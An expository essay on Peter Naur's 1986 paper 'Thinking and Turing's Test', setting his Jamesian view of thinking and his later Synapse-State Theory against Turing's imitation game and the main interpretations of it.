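# Peter Naur's essay "Thinking and Turing's Test" and his rejection of the imitation game

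## Turing's proposal and how Naur came to criticise it

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published "Thinking and Turing's Test", a thirteen-page essay, in 1986. In it he rejects Alan Turing's proposal to ask whether a machine could pass for a human being in a typed conversation, instead of asking whether machines think. Naur argues that Turing misconceived thinking from the outset by treating it as something that somebody or something does.

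### The imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" The obvious first step would be to define "machine" and "think". But Turing reasoned that if the definitions had to follow ordinary usage, the answer would come from a survey of how people use the words, something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. Instead of defining the terms, he replaced the question with one he considered closely related to it and much less ambiguous.

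The new question concerns a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a questioner (C), who may be of either sex. C knows them only as X and Y and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. The players communicate by teleprinter or some equivalent, so that C can't identify them by voice. A tries to make C answer wrongly, so if C asks about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. B tries to help C. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since A can type the same thing.

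Turing then asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often if a machine took the part of A as when the players are a man and a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, points out that the game with a man and a woman supplies the error rate against which to score the machine. Turing was less clear about whom the machine should imitate. Taken literally, the first version has it impersonating a woman, but later in the paper a man plays B, and in a 1952 discussion Turing described the machine's task as pretending to be a man. Copeland thinks Turing probably never meant the impersonation of a woman to be the point. In the usual reading, the imitation game is a contest in which a questioner, using only typed messages, tries to tell a machine from a human being. It becomes the "Turing test" when someone uses it as a criterion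 of whether the machine thinks.

Turing also valued the typed messages because they separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. He saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, or in penalising it for doing badly in beauty competitions. Questions and answers can also cover almost any subject. His examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, a small chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum and is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error, but a machine in this game would have to imitate slow and fallible arithmetic.

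That example points to an objection that Turing raised himself. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because he calculates too slowly. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. Turing called the objection very strong, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the game well. Copeland infers that Turing was not defining thinking. A machine could think and still lose, so winning is at most a sufficient sign of thinking.

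Turing also limited the machines in the game to digital computers, which pass from one definite state to another under the control of stored instructions. This restriction is milder than it looks, because a single digital computer with enough storage and speed and the right program can mimic any discrete-state machine. So the question became whether any imaginable digital computer would do well in the game, and testing the limited computers of 1950 could not settle it.

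Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> (in effect, binary digits; the Manchester machine of the day had roughly 165,000) to play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Blind guessing would give 50 per cent, so a machine could fulfil the prediction and still be identified more often than by chance. The 70 per cent figure is only a prediction in the paper, though people often treat it as a pass mark. The standard Turing set was the questioner's error rate with a man and a woman, and he gave no number for that. He thought the original question, whether machines can think, was too meaningless to deserve discussion, and he expected that by the end of the century educated people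 would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

### From astronomy to datalogy

Naur was among the first people to use computers outside the teams that built them. As a young astronomer at Cambridge in 1950 and 1951, he worked on a program to calculate the perturbed motions of minor planets on the EDSAC, one of the first stored-program computers. Brinch Hansen (2002) writes in *Nomination of Dr. Peter Naur for the ACM Turing Award* that Naur received a doctorate in astronomy in 1957 and two years later took a post at the Danish computing laboratory Regnecentralen, where he joined the international effort to design the programming language Algol 60.

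Thirteen people produced the final design, and Naur edited the report that defined it. To describe the grammar, he used an improved version of a notation that the American computer scientist John Backus had devised. Each rule defines how to build one kind of expression from others. For instance, a whole number is either a single digit or a whole number followed by a digit. Together, such rules specify exactly which texts are grammatical, independently of any particular computer. Programmers still call the notation Backus-Naur Form.

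Naur saw this as descriptive work, like astronomy. In his Turing Award lecture, *Computing Versus Human Thinking* (2007), he traced this attitude to Bertrand Russell, whose work he took up around 1955. Russell denied that causes are the central business of science, and Naur understood this to mean that astronomers describe things rather than find causes or do logic. He applied the idea to Algol, where he saw the form of description as the crucial issue, and eventually to science and scholarship in general. By the 1990s he held that coherent descriptions are at the core of both, and that logic and rules cannot account for them. *Peter Naur's Turing Award speech* (2007), a listener's report of the lecture, credits this outlook with much of his contribution to computing and adds that it could make him rather dismissive of other people's work.

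This outlook also helps to explain why a test for thinking would appeal so little to Naur. Someone who takes science to consist of description will first want to know whether an author has described thinking correctly, and will care much less about whether a machine could pass a test.

In keeping with this, Naur proposed "datalogy", the study of data and data processes, as a better name for his subject than "computer science". The University of Copenhagen adopted the term, and in 1969 offered him the first Danish professorship in the field. *Peter Naur a founding father of computer science*, a profile from DIKU, the department that grew out of that chair, dates his growing preoccupation with the possibility of artificial intelligence to the 1970s. Naur concluded that artificial intelligence was not possible.

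### What programmers know

Naur came to write about minds by way of studying programmers. Going by the titles in Beebe's (2026) bibliography of his work, he published an experiment on program development in 1972, a study of what happens during program development in 1974, and a paper that drew on diaries in 1983. From these studies, and from how mathematicians and programmers use formal notation, Naur concluded that the claims made for formal specifications as a tool for human programmers were unjustified. He therefore needed another account of what a good programmer has.

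Naur presented *Programming as Theory Building* as a keynote address in Copenhagen in August 1984 and published it the following year (Naur, 1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, of how the running program deals with some affair in the world. He considered documentation and even the program text secondary.

Two cases had persuaded him. In the first, group A had written a good compiler (a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions), and group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B was highly motivated and had the annotated program, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would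 have destroyed the compiler's structure. Members of group A saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions within the existing design. Later, other programmers took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

The second case concerned a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. Other groups, which had full documentation and guidance on using the system, regularly ran into problems that these programmers solved easily.

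To describe what the experienced programmers had, Naur drew on *The Concept of Mind*, by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle distinguished intelligent activity from intellectual activity. People who fish well or make good jokes act intelligently, in that they do the thing well, notice their lapses and learn from others. They need not be following rules, and they cannot always be, because a rule can be applied well or badly, so each rule would need another rule for applying it, without end. Intellectual activity also requires a theory in Ryle's sense, and someone who has one can both do the thing and explain it, justify it, argue about it and answer queries.

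Applied to programming, this gives three abilities that in Naur's view go beyond anything written down. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and vice versa. The programmer can also say why each part is as it is. Finally, the programmer can see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and use that resemblance to fit it in. Naur emphasised this last ability most. He held that people recognise similarities between situations much as they recognise faces, tunes or the taste of wine, without criteria that anyone could write down. Similarly, understanding Newton's mechanics requires both knowing that force equals mass times acceleration and seeing that the law applies to pendulums and planets alike.

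Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the computer goes on producing useful results, and that reviving the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He also concluded that no method, in the sense of a fixed sequence of steps, can be the right one for building a theory. He objected to the belief that people perform best when they follow rules like machines, and remarked that it fit well with the notion, which he found common among computer people, that the human mind works like a computer.

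Naur's cases only partly support the claim that no documentation could ever suffice. They are anecdotes, from his own experience or from people close to the work, and they show good documentation falling short on particular occasions. The claim is much broader than that and depends on his argument about similarity. One can accept that nobody can write down the criteria for recognising a face and still think that a machine might come to recognise faces by some other means.

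In 1985 Naur described a kind of knowledge by what its possessor can do and say, which is also awkward for his later criticism of Turing. A questioner at a teleprinter could ask for explanations, justifications and answers to queries, so Naur's description was fairly close to the evidence that Turing proposed to collect. Naur did insist that none of the answers fully expresses the theory itself. He also lost patience with Ryle, and his *Antiphilosophical Dictionary*, which came out in English in 2001, places Ryle among the philosophers whose statements about mental life have no empirical support.

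### The essay and the award

While he was working this out, Naur began reviewing books on artificial intelligence and cognitive science for the journal *Computing Reviews*. His first review, in February 1985, was of *Machine Intelligence and Related Topics* by the British artificial-intelligence researcher Donald Michie. Naur later recalled that, across these reviews, he repeatedly found authors arguing about the mind in words such as "consciousness", "knowledge" and "intelligence" that did not clearly denote anything, and that they did not know the work of the American psychologist William James. From 1986 he set out to expose the problem in a series of studies, including one on Turing's paper.

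"Thinking and Turing's Test" appeared in 1986 in BIT, volume 26, issue 2, pages 175 to 187. BIT was a Nordic journal for computer science and numerical mathematics, and Naur had been one of its editors since it began in 1960. It had few readers. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, whom Brinch Hansen quotes, blamed its limited circulation for the neglect of an important paper on reasoning about programs that Naur had published there twenty years earlier. The Turing essay did get some notice from reviewers. One, in a few lines preserved with the essay's catalogue entry, praised the analysis of Turing's paper as exhaustive and pertinent, but thought that Naur had strayed from Turing's aim and found his alternative unconvincing. In 1992 Naur reprinted the essay in his collection *Computing: A Human Activity*, on pages 485 to 497, with the review of Michie directly after it.

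Naur was famous for other work. Per Brinch Hansen, a Danish-born computer scientist at Syracuse University, nominated him in 2002 for the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Brinch Hansen based the nomination on Algol 60, compilers and programming method, and did not include the 1986 essay in his list of references. Naur received the 2005 award for his work on programming languages, compiler design and the practice of programming, but he used his award lecture to talk about human thinking. He called it "ironic" to be giving a lecture named after Turing, since part of his work had explicitly rejected the Turing test.

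## The evidence of Turing's text: does his argument rest on a false notion of thinking?

Naur's award lecture condenses the argument of "Thinking and Turing's Test" into two sentences, and the reconstruction below rests on them. Naur holds that Turing's whole argumentation is invalid, basically because Turing starts from a fallacious notion of thinking as "something done by somebody or something". Against this he sets what William James called the first fact of psychology, that thinking goes on. Written out, the argument runs:

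1. Turing's argument takes thinking to be something that somebody or something does.
2. Nobody and nothing does thinking. Thinking goes on.
3. An argument about thinking that starts from a false notion of it fails as a whole.
4. Therefore Turing's whole argument fails.

Naur's case depends on the assumption that a false notion of thinking would make Turing's whole argument fail, but he does not state it. Logicians would also object to his word "invalid", since an argument with a false premise is still valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. Naur had little patience with logic and presumably meant that the argument is worthless.

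Whether James described thinking correctly is a question for psychology. Even if he did, we still need to establish whether Turing held the notion of thinking that Naur attributes to him, and how much of Turing's argument depends on it.

### How Turing spoke of thinking

Turing's wording gives Naur some support. When Turing asks whether the game is unfair to machines, he imagines that they might "carry out something which ought to be described as thinking" but which differs from what a man does. His opening question, "Can machines think?", also needs a thinker as its subject.

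Grammar is weak evidence, though. People sleep, blush and grow old, and nobody takes these to be things they perform. And when Turing was asked to define thinking, in a radio discussion that the BBC recorded in London on 10 January 1952, his answer came close to James's view. The other speakers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, were the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing did not want to give a definition, but said that if he had to, he could probably only call thinking "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He saw no need to agree on a definition, and thought it more important to separate the properties of a brain, or of a man, that they wanted to discuss from those they didn't. A radio remark from 1952 can't settle what he assumed in 1950, but it is hard to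 reconcile with a firm belief that thinking is a deed.

The complaint about Turing's psychology does not need this premise, as an earlier objection by the philosopher Wolfe Mays shows. Mays had taken part in the Manchester seminars on mind and machine in 1949, shortly before Turing wrote his paper. In *Can Machines Think*, Mays (1952) objected that discussing thinking in the abstract obscures how thoroughly feeling and willing are mixed up in it. Naur's dissatisfaction is much like this, but Mays called thinking a complex activity. One can therefore hold that Turing left out most of mental life and still accept that thinking is something people do.

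### What the game needs

We can test whether Turing depends on the notion by replacing "Can machines think?" with "Could thinking go on in a machine?" Naur could hardly object to this wording, since he writes freely of a person's stream of thought and so accepts that thinking goes on in somebody. Turing could have opened his paper with this question, found it just as unclear as the original, and proposed the same game.

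A defender of Naur can make a stronger case from the distinction between deeds and occurrences. Some activities consist in getting a result. A machine that finds the sum of two numbers has added them, whatever happens inside it. If thinking were like adding, with intelligent conversation as its result, a machine that produced the conversation would have thought. But an actor can groan convincingly without being in pain. If thinking is an occurrence, as pain is, then a perfect conversation doesn't settle whether any thinking went on. So the notion of thinking as a deed does make it easier to infer from a good performance that a machine thinks.

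Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he still connected his game to thinking. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that Turing described the new question as a more accurate form of the old one and the game as his "criterion for 'thinking'". If he had dropped the original question entirely, Naur's charge would not apply to him, but a machine's victory would show nothing about thinking. Because he kept the connection, he needs some principle that leads from good answers to thinking. That principle could be that answers of this quality would be a good reason to believe that the machine thinks, which is compatible with James.

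A test can still work when a false theory has ruined the definition that goes with it. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that heat was a weightless fluid, but their thermometers worked because mercury expands when it warms. This comparison only partly helps Turing, because the chemists could check a thermometer against melting ice and boiling water. Nobody has a similar check for whether a machine thinks, and the familiar cases in which good conversation goes with thinking are all human. Judging whether the connection extends to machines requires some idea of what thinking is and what it depends on, so Naur was right to ask for one. How much its absence matters depends on what Turing presented the game as.

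### Definition or evidence

The psychologist Robert French, in *The Turing Test*, a survey of the first fifty years of debate, credits Turing with an "elegant operational definition of thinking". On this reading, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* calls orthodox, a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a human being's. As early as 1956, John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two founders of artificial intelligence, wrote of "the Turing definition of thinking". As Gonçalves relates, they liked it because it was operational and involved no metaphysical notions such as consciousness or the ego. Its drawback, they thought, was that a machine might satisfy it by looking up its replies in a suitable dictionary.

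Naur's objection is strongest against anyone who defines thinking as nothing more than success in the game. If thinking is a stream of thoughts and feelings, that definition is false. A defender can answer that the definition only gives the word a new use and so can't be false. But then a machine could satisfy it without thinking in the usual sense, which is what most people mean when they ask whether machines think. Even if the objection succeeds, the mistake is to equate thinking with a performance. McCarthy and Shannon praised a definition without an ego, which suggests that people can make this mistake without believing in a doer behind the thoughts.

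But Turing probably did not mean to define thinking. He allowed that a machine might think and still lose the imitation game, which the words "if and only if" rule out, and he declined to give a definition on the radio.

Turing's paper fits better with the more modest claim that winning the imitation game would be evidence of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes this claim from the view that winning would logically guarantee thought. The American philosopher James Moor argued for the evidential reading in the 1970s. He held that good play would justify inferring that a machine thinks, much as people infer that others think, and that further evidence could overturn the inference.

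The logic of such an inference is easy to write down. Let T stand for "thinking goes on in this machine" and W for "the machine wins". By Bayes' theorem, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds of a hypothesis,

odds of T after a win = odds of T before × P(W | T) / P(W | not T).

The last fraction is the probability of a win if thinking goes on in the machine, divided by the probability of a win if it doesn't. If the fraction is greater than one, winning is evidence of thinking. The formula is the same whether thinking is a deed or an occurrence. To show that the game is worthless as evidence, Naur would have to argue that a machine without thought is about as likely to win as one with it. James's remark that thinking goes on doesn't establish that. Naur would need actual or imagined cases of good conversation without thought, or an account of how machines produce such conversation.

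Naur could accept a win in the game as evidence of thinking and still be unconvinced. To take invented numbers, if he put the odds that a computer thinks at one to a thousand, and a win were twenty times as likely with thinking as without it, the odds after a win would be only one to fifty. His later belief that the nervous system has no similarity whatever to a computer would make the starting odds very low. Someone who starts from such low odds might reasonably ask for more than typed messages. The cognitive scientist Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, describes a scale of tests that runs from matching fragments of human ability, through the pen-pal version that most people mean by the Turing test, to matching everything a body can do in the world, and then to matching the fine workings inside. If thinking depends on particular processes in nervous tissue, one would want to go well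 beyond the pen-pal version.

Turing claimed less for the experiment than people often suppose. In a passage that Gonçalves quotes, he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. That view was a forecast that machines would play the imitation game well and that educated people would come to speak of them as thinking. A successful experiment would confirm the forecast but would not show that those people were right.

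### A concept that depends on the observer

The philosopher Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, rejects the standard view that Turing judged machines by their behaviour alone. She points out that the result of the game is a fact about the questioner, namely whether he or she makes the right identification. If Turing had only wanted to measure what a machine can do, he could have set it a series of tasks instead of hiding it, giving it a human rival and telling it to deceive. The result's dependence on the questioner is also a difficulty for Moor, since a gullible questioner can let a poor machine win.

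Proudfoot starts from a 1948 report by Turing, whose last section is titled "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". Turing remarks there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He then describes an early imitation game, in which a person plays chess against a human opponent and against a "paper machine", someone who works out moves by following written rules. He reports that the player may find it quite hard to tell which is which.

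Proudfoot concludes from this that Turing treated thinking much as many philosophers treat colour. They hold that looking red to normal people in normal light is part of what makes a tomato red. Similarly, on this reading, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average questioner in a game that may range over any subject. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a thinking machine could fail to meet it. The words "in the actual world" exclude machines that could exist only in imagination, such as one with a stored reply to every possible conversation.

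If Proudfoot is right, Naur misidentified Turing's notion of thinking, because a machine's thinking would depend partly on somebody else's response and would not simply be something the machine does. But Turing's notion would then conflict more sharply with James. My thoughts go on whether or not anyone is reading my messages, and they would not start because a stranger found the messages intelligent. Proudfoot's condition allows for thinking that nobody notices, but it also counts a machine as thinking because of the impression it makes. Somebody who begins from the experience of thinking has good reason to reject that step.

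The evidence for Proudfoot's reading is disputed. Turing adds in the 1948 report that one man might consider an object intelligent while another would not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, takes the passage as a sign that Turing knew how readily people imagine intelligence in a machine, and expected experts to explain it away. On this reading, Turing was describing how people judge intelligence, without necessarily offering a theory of what it is. His remarks are brief and consistent with either reading.

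### An imaginary experiment

Gonçalves argues that the imitation game is a thought experiment. Turing's paper contains several versions of the game. The players are a man and a woman, then a machine and a woman, then two machines, then a machine and a man, and the computer acquires more storage, more speed and a suitable program along the way. Critics have complained that nobody could run such a loosely specified experiment. Gonçalves thinks that varying the game is Turing's method, and compares it with what the physicist Ernst Mach wrote about imaginary experiments. Mach's example was a falling stone. If we imagine carrying it higher and higher, we never reach a point where we would expect it to stop falling, so we come to think of the moon as falling too. Turing likewise begins with imitations that everyone accepts, a man passing for a woman in a party game and a digital computer mimicking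 another machine, and then asks why imitation should stop short of a human being.

According to Gonçalves, Turing chose conversation for his test as a concession to his opponents. He had used chess as his example for several years, but in 1949 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules could be specified. Jefferson singled out speech as the mark of human intelligence, and would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing's concession follows the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that the idealisations in an imaginary experiment must be acceptable to the other side.

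If so, Turing could borrow his opponents' standard without having a theory of thinking of his own. To answer the claim that machines will never master language, one need only show that it is badly supported. Turing spends the longest part of the paper using the game to answer nine objections to thinking machines, and he admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments. Naur therefore has less to refute than the phrase "whole argumentation" suggests.

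The layout of the paper supports the same conclusion. Of its 28 pages, the proposal to replace the question takes up a little over three, the explanation of digital computers six, and the objections and learning machines more than eighteen. Everything Turing says about the universality of digital computers would stand without the proposal. So would his reply to the objection that the nervous system varies continuously while a computer moves in steps. He answers that a digital computer can imitate a continuous calculating machine closely enough when both have to work out the value of π. Whether that reply is adequate for brains does not depend on whether thinking is a deed.

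In the short review kept with the catalogue entry for *Thinking and Turing's test*, the reviewer complains that Naur strayed from Turing's aim. The reviewer has a point if Turing mainly wanted to make his contemporaries less certain that machines could not think. But if Turing wanted to define thinking, the complaint is wrong, because whether a definition fits what it defines is clearly relevant. The reviewer also finds Naur's alternative unconvincing but gives no reason.

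Gonçalves's defence is not entirely convincing either. He addresses six common criticisms, including that the test rewards deception, that it makes a poor benchmark and that Turing contradicts himself, but Naur's is not among them. Gonçalves also argues that a machine qualifies only if nobody built it specially to pass. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that they produce a structure fixed in advance. This rule would strengthen the test, because it would take into account how the machine came by its answers. But it is hard to find in the 1950 paper, where Turing suggests that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the questioner.

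Turing was also not neutral about whether machines could think. In a doctoral thesis, Gonçalves (2020) finds that Turing held a realist view of a mechanical mind, which he hoped to reproduce in a computer. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, Turing wrote that a machine of this kind would not be a man but "another species of the thinking genus". Naur could fairly ask what the members of this genus have in common. The imitation game helps to decide whether something belongs to the genus, but it doesn't answer that question, and Naur's complaint from the start was that Turing gave no description of thinking.

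### Naur's own test for understanding

A year before the essay, in "Programming as Theory Building", Naur himself treated explanations and answers to queries as marks of understanding. Turing did the same in his reply to Jefferson. He observed that examiners already use the game, without the second player, under the name of *viva voce*, to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner questions a witness about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests that "a winter's day" would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The witness justifies a choice of words much as Naur's programmer justifies a part of a program.

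Naur can fairly reply that an examiner who questions a student, or a colleague who questions a programmer, takes for granted that the other person thinks. The answers show whether that person understands the subject. Turing wanted answers to settle whether the respondent thinks at all, which the examiner never had to ask. A method that distinguishes understanding from rote learning in people may not distinguish things that think from things that don't. Naur could therefore keep his test for programmers and reject Turing's test for machines.

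The reply gives up some of the original argument, however. The objection is now that the evidence has been carried too far from the cases that make it trustworthy, and this objection would be just as strong if thinking were a deed. Naur also continued to connect thought with conduct. By 1995 he described knowing as a matter of habits or dispositions that guide a person's stream of consciousness, and in the award lecture he held that thoughts control voluntary actions. If so, what people say is among the effects of their thinking and can be evidence of it. The phrase "theory building" also describes something that programmers do. Naur has to allow that people carry out mental work, such as programming or composing a reply, while thinking goes on in them. The typed conversation in Turing's game is work of that kind, so the observation that thinking is not a deed cannot settle whether a machine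 could do it without any thinking going on.

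## The evidence of experience and of the nervous system

Instead of a test, Naur offered James's description of thinking from *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James opens his chapter on the stream of thought by breaking with other textbooks, which started from simple sensations and built the rest of the mind out of them. He objects that nobody ever had a simple sensation by itself. In his view, a psychologist may assume at the outset only that "thinking of some sort goes on". James would have preferred to say "it thinks", as we say "it rains", because that would state the fact with the fewest assumptions, but English doesn't allow it.

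Most of the chapter is about how thinking goes on. Thoughts never repeat. Each time we hear the same piano note, we are in a different state. Thoughts also run into one another. When thunder breaks a silence, our experience of the thunder includes the silence that has just ended. James compares the stream of thought to the life of a bird, in which flights alternate with perchings. We notice the perchings, such as a word or an image, and overlook the flights, in which we feel a relation or a direction. Whatever we have clearly in mind also has what he calls a fringe, a dim awareness of related things. Someone trying to remember a name has no name in mind, yet rejects wrong ones immediately. James found that the gap left by forgetting "Spalding" felt quite unlike the gap left by forgetting "Bowles".

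In his award lecture, Naur explained this with the example of his mother. He had been able to think of her all his life and always knew that he was thinking of her, but the thought was different each time. She was the core of the thought, and the fringe changed. Association, the habitual connection between things that have been in mind together, brings the next thing out of the fringe.

A typed conversation captures very little of this, and James gives an example that would have helped Naur's case. People reading aloud can seem intelligent while understanding almost none of the book, because they anticipate the grammar accurately enough to give each sentence the right expression. The example is weaker against Turing than it seems, because the sentences are somebody else's and a few questions about the book, of the kind Turing's oral examiner asks, would expose such a reader. The reader also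 has a stream of thought throughout, even if it has little to do with the book.

### Whose thoughts?

Naur used James's first fact to contradict the notion that somebody or something does the thinking. James draws the contrast much less sharply in his chapter. He uses "thinking" for every form of consciousness, including hearing thunder, which nobody would call a deed. Turing was asking about intellectual capacities, which James describes in more active terms. James writes of "voluntary thinking", which revolves around some topic or problem, and one of his five main characteristics of thought is that it is always choosing some of its objects and rejecting others.

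Another of James's five characteristics of thought, that every thought tends to be part of a personal consciousness, is a bigger difficulty for Naur. James argues that each thought in a lecture room belongs with the other thoughts of the person who has it, and that we would have no means of discovering a thought that was nobody's. The closest example he could find came from the French psychologist Pierre Janet, who held that patients in a cataleptic trance had isolated sensations that no self was aware of. Janet admitted that even these tended to develop a memory, and James concluded that they were no important exception. Two pages after the remark about rain, James writes that everyone finds "I think" and "I feel" in experience, and not merely that there are thoughts and feelings.

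Naur did not discuss this passage in the lecture. He could have answered that having a thought is different from performing it, just as somebody has a headache without performing it. James would have agreed up to a point, since he saw no need for a soul behind the thoughts and concluded that the passing thought is itself the thinker. His account counts against the picture of a mind that stands apart from its thoughts and operates them, but it does not support leaving out the "somebody" who has them. If thinking, like rain, belonged to no one, we could ask whether it goes on in a computer just as we ask whether it is raining in Copenhagen. On James's account, we also have to ask whether there is anyone there whose thinking it would be.

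### Other people's thoughts

James calls the separation between minds absolute, because no thought ever comes into direct view of a thought in another mind. People can therefore learn from experience what their own thinking is like, but they have to infer what everyone else's is like. This is the problem of other minds, and it is the main objection to settling the matter by appeal to experience.

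Turing gave a version of the reply in 1950, when he answered Jefferson's demand that a machine write a sonnet from felt emotion and know that it had written it. Jefferson did not believe that any mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. Turing took this as a rejection of his test and pushed it to the extreme. If only feeling counts, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. It could describe its feelings afterwards, but nobody would be justified in taking any notice. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, and two people who reasoned like this would each be liable to believe that they alone thought. Turing observed that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about it for ever. He expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to give it up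 rather than accept solipsism. He did not deny that consciousness was mysterious, but he thought his own question could be answered without solving the mystery.

Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, a running commentary on Turing's paper, says Turing is "dead wrong" to equate Jefferson's argument with solipsism, the belief that only oneself exists and everything else is one's dream. Jefferson's argument needs only the much weaker claim that we can't know for certain whether anyone else has a mind. That claim is true, and people who accept it can still have good reasons to believe in other minds.

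Harnad combines a starting point like Naur's with a method like Turing's. He holds that thinking is a form of consciousness, and that we can say what it is by pointing to an experience we all have, but that we can judge it in others only by what they do. We don't doubt that our neighbours have minds, because they behave as we do, and Harnad thinks we would have no more reason to doubt it of anything else that nobody could tell from a human being. He would require a machine to pass for human for a lifetime, in action as well as in conversation, not just for five minutes of typing. So one can agree with James about what thinking is and still judge machines by their performance.

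This would be easier to accept if Harnad had a better argument that the material doesn't matter. He points out that we never consider what other people are made of when we judge their minds. But everyone we have judged this way had a human nervous system, so our success doesn't show how good a guide behaviour would be without one. In his earlier paper, Harnad concedes that our confidence falls as creatures become less like us, and that some details of how a brain works are surely essential to having a mind, but he says nobody can know which. He imagines learning that nine friends of forty years are all man-made, and that three of them work quite differently from us inside. He expects us to refuse to deprive any of the nine of their civil rights. That seems the right decision, but we might make it out of caution, without being convinced that all nine think.

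### The Synapse-State Theory

Naur later proposed an answer to the question of which details matter, but it dates from 2003 and can't have been part of the case he made in 1986. In November of that year he was looking for the physical basis of habit and closely read *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* by Charles Sherrington, a British physiologist who had studied how dogs scratch themselves, among other things. In an earlier chapter of the *Principles*, James attributes habit to plasticity, meaning that a structure yields to an influence, but not all at once, and then tends to keep its new form. He supposed that nerve currents wear paths through the brain, but admitted that nobody could say in detail what changes. Naur decided that the plasticity was in the synapses, the junctions between neurons, and called his account the Synapse-State Theory.

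In this theory, excitation travels along neurons, crosses synapses and adds up in nodes where neurons meet. There are about 100,000 central nodes, each embodying something the person is acquainted with, such as a mother or a composer. A synapse links every pair of these nodes, for a total of about five billion (Naur says on the order of ten billion). Naur explains association by changes in how well these synapses conduct. They conduct poorly in a newborn child, but whenever two nodes are active at once, the synapse between them conducts better. The improvement fades over years if the two are never active together again.

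Other synapses work faster. One kind gives a node a burst of extra excitation for about a second, which is attention. A slower kind gives it excitation that dies away over about 20 seconds, so what we have just thought of lingers. Others connect the central nodes to the senses, muscles and glands. Naur thought training of the muscles fades within weeks or months, and remarked that a figure practised on the flute gets noticeably worse within a week.

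His main example is someone hearing the question "When was Mozart's birthday?" The sounds excite many nodes connected with hearing. Several of these have well-worn synapses to the central node for Mozart, where their excitations add up until they trigger attention, and the slower synapse then keeps the node active for some seconds. The word "birthday" excites a second node in the same way. Excitation spreads from the Mozart node to the nodes for Salieri, Salzburg, symphony, admiration and 1756, among others, and from the birthday node to those for birth, date and, again, 1756. All these make up the fringe. The 1756 node receives excitation from both sides, so it becomes active enough to attract attention, and other synapses can then set off the muscles that pronounce the number. Meanwhile the admiration node has activated a muscle, and sense cells that respond to the muscle produce a feeling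 of admiration. Naur stressed that this involves no "language processing" and no container for memories.

But 1756 is the year of Mozart's birth, and his birthday was 27 January. Adding up associations produces something connected with both words, which may not be what the questioner wanted to know. It is also hard to see how the network would distinguish "Did Salieri admire Mozart?" from "Did Mozart admire Salieri?", since both questions excite the same nodes. Naur could reply that the names come in a different order and so fade at different times, but he would still have to explain how this changes the answer. James also thought that we feel relations as well as things, including a feeling of "if" and a feeling of "but", and Naur's diagram has no obvious place for these feelings.

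### Does a computer have plastic elements?

Naur concluded from the theory that human thinking is basically a matter of the plasticity of the nervous system's elements, while computers "have no plastic elements". He therefore considered computing the wrong way to describe thinking.

In January 2007, the month the lecture appeared in print, the computer scientist Lemire wrote in a blog post, *Turing award recipient tears apart artificial intelligence*, that he was not sure why one couldn't model the nervous system in a Turing machine. His own concerns were practical ones, that the computing time might grow much faster than the number of neurons and that small numerical errors might grow out of control. He thought Naur's point would hold if the computations turned out to be prohibitive.

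For Naur's own model, at least, the storage is no obstacle. He gives no formulas, but it is easy to write a simple version of his rule for the central synapses. Let *a* and *b* be the activity of two nodes, each between 0 and 1, and let *w* be the conductivity of the synapse between them. At each step,

new *w* = *w* + *r* × *a* × *b* − *d* × *w*.

*r* sets how fast the connection strengthens, and *d*, which is much smaller, sets how fast it fades. If either node is inactive, *a* × *b* is zero and *w* only fades. A computer can store *w* as a number and repeat the calculation for every pair of nodes. At four bytes each, five billion numbers take up 20 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good desktop computer.

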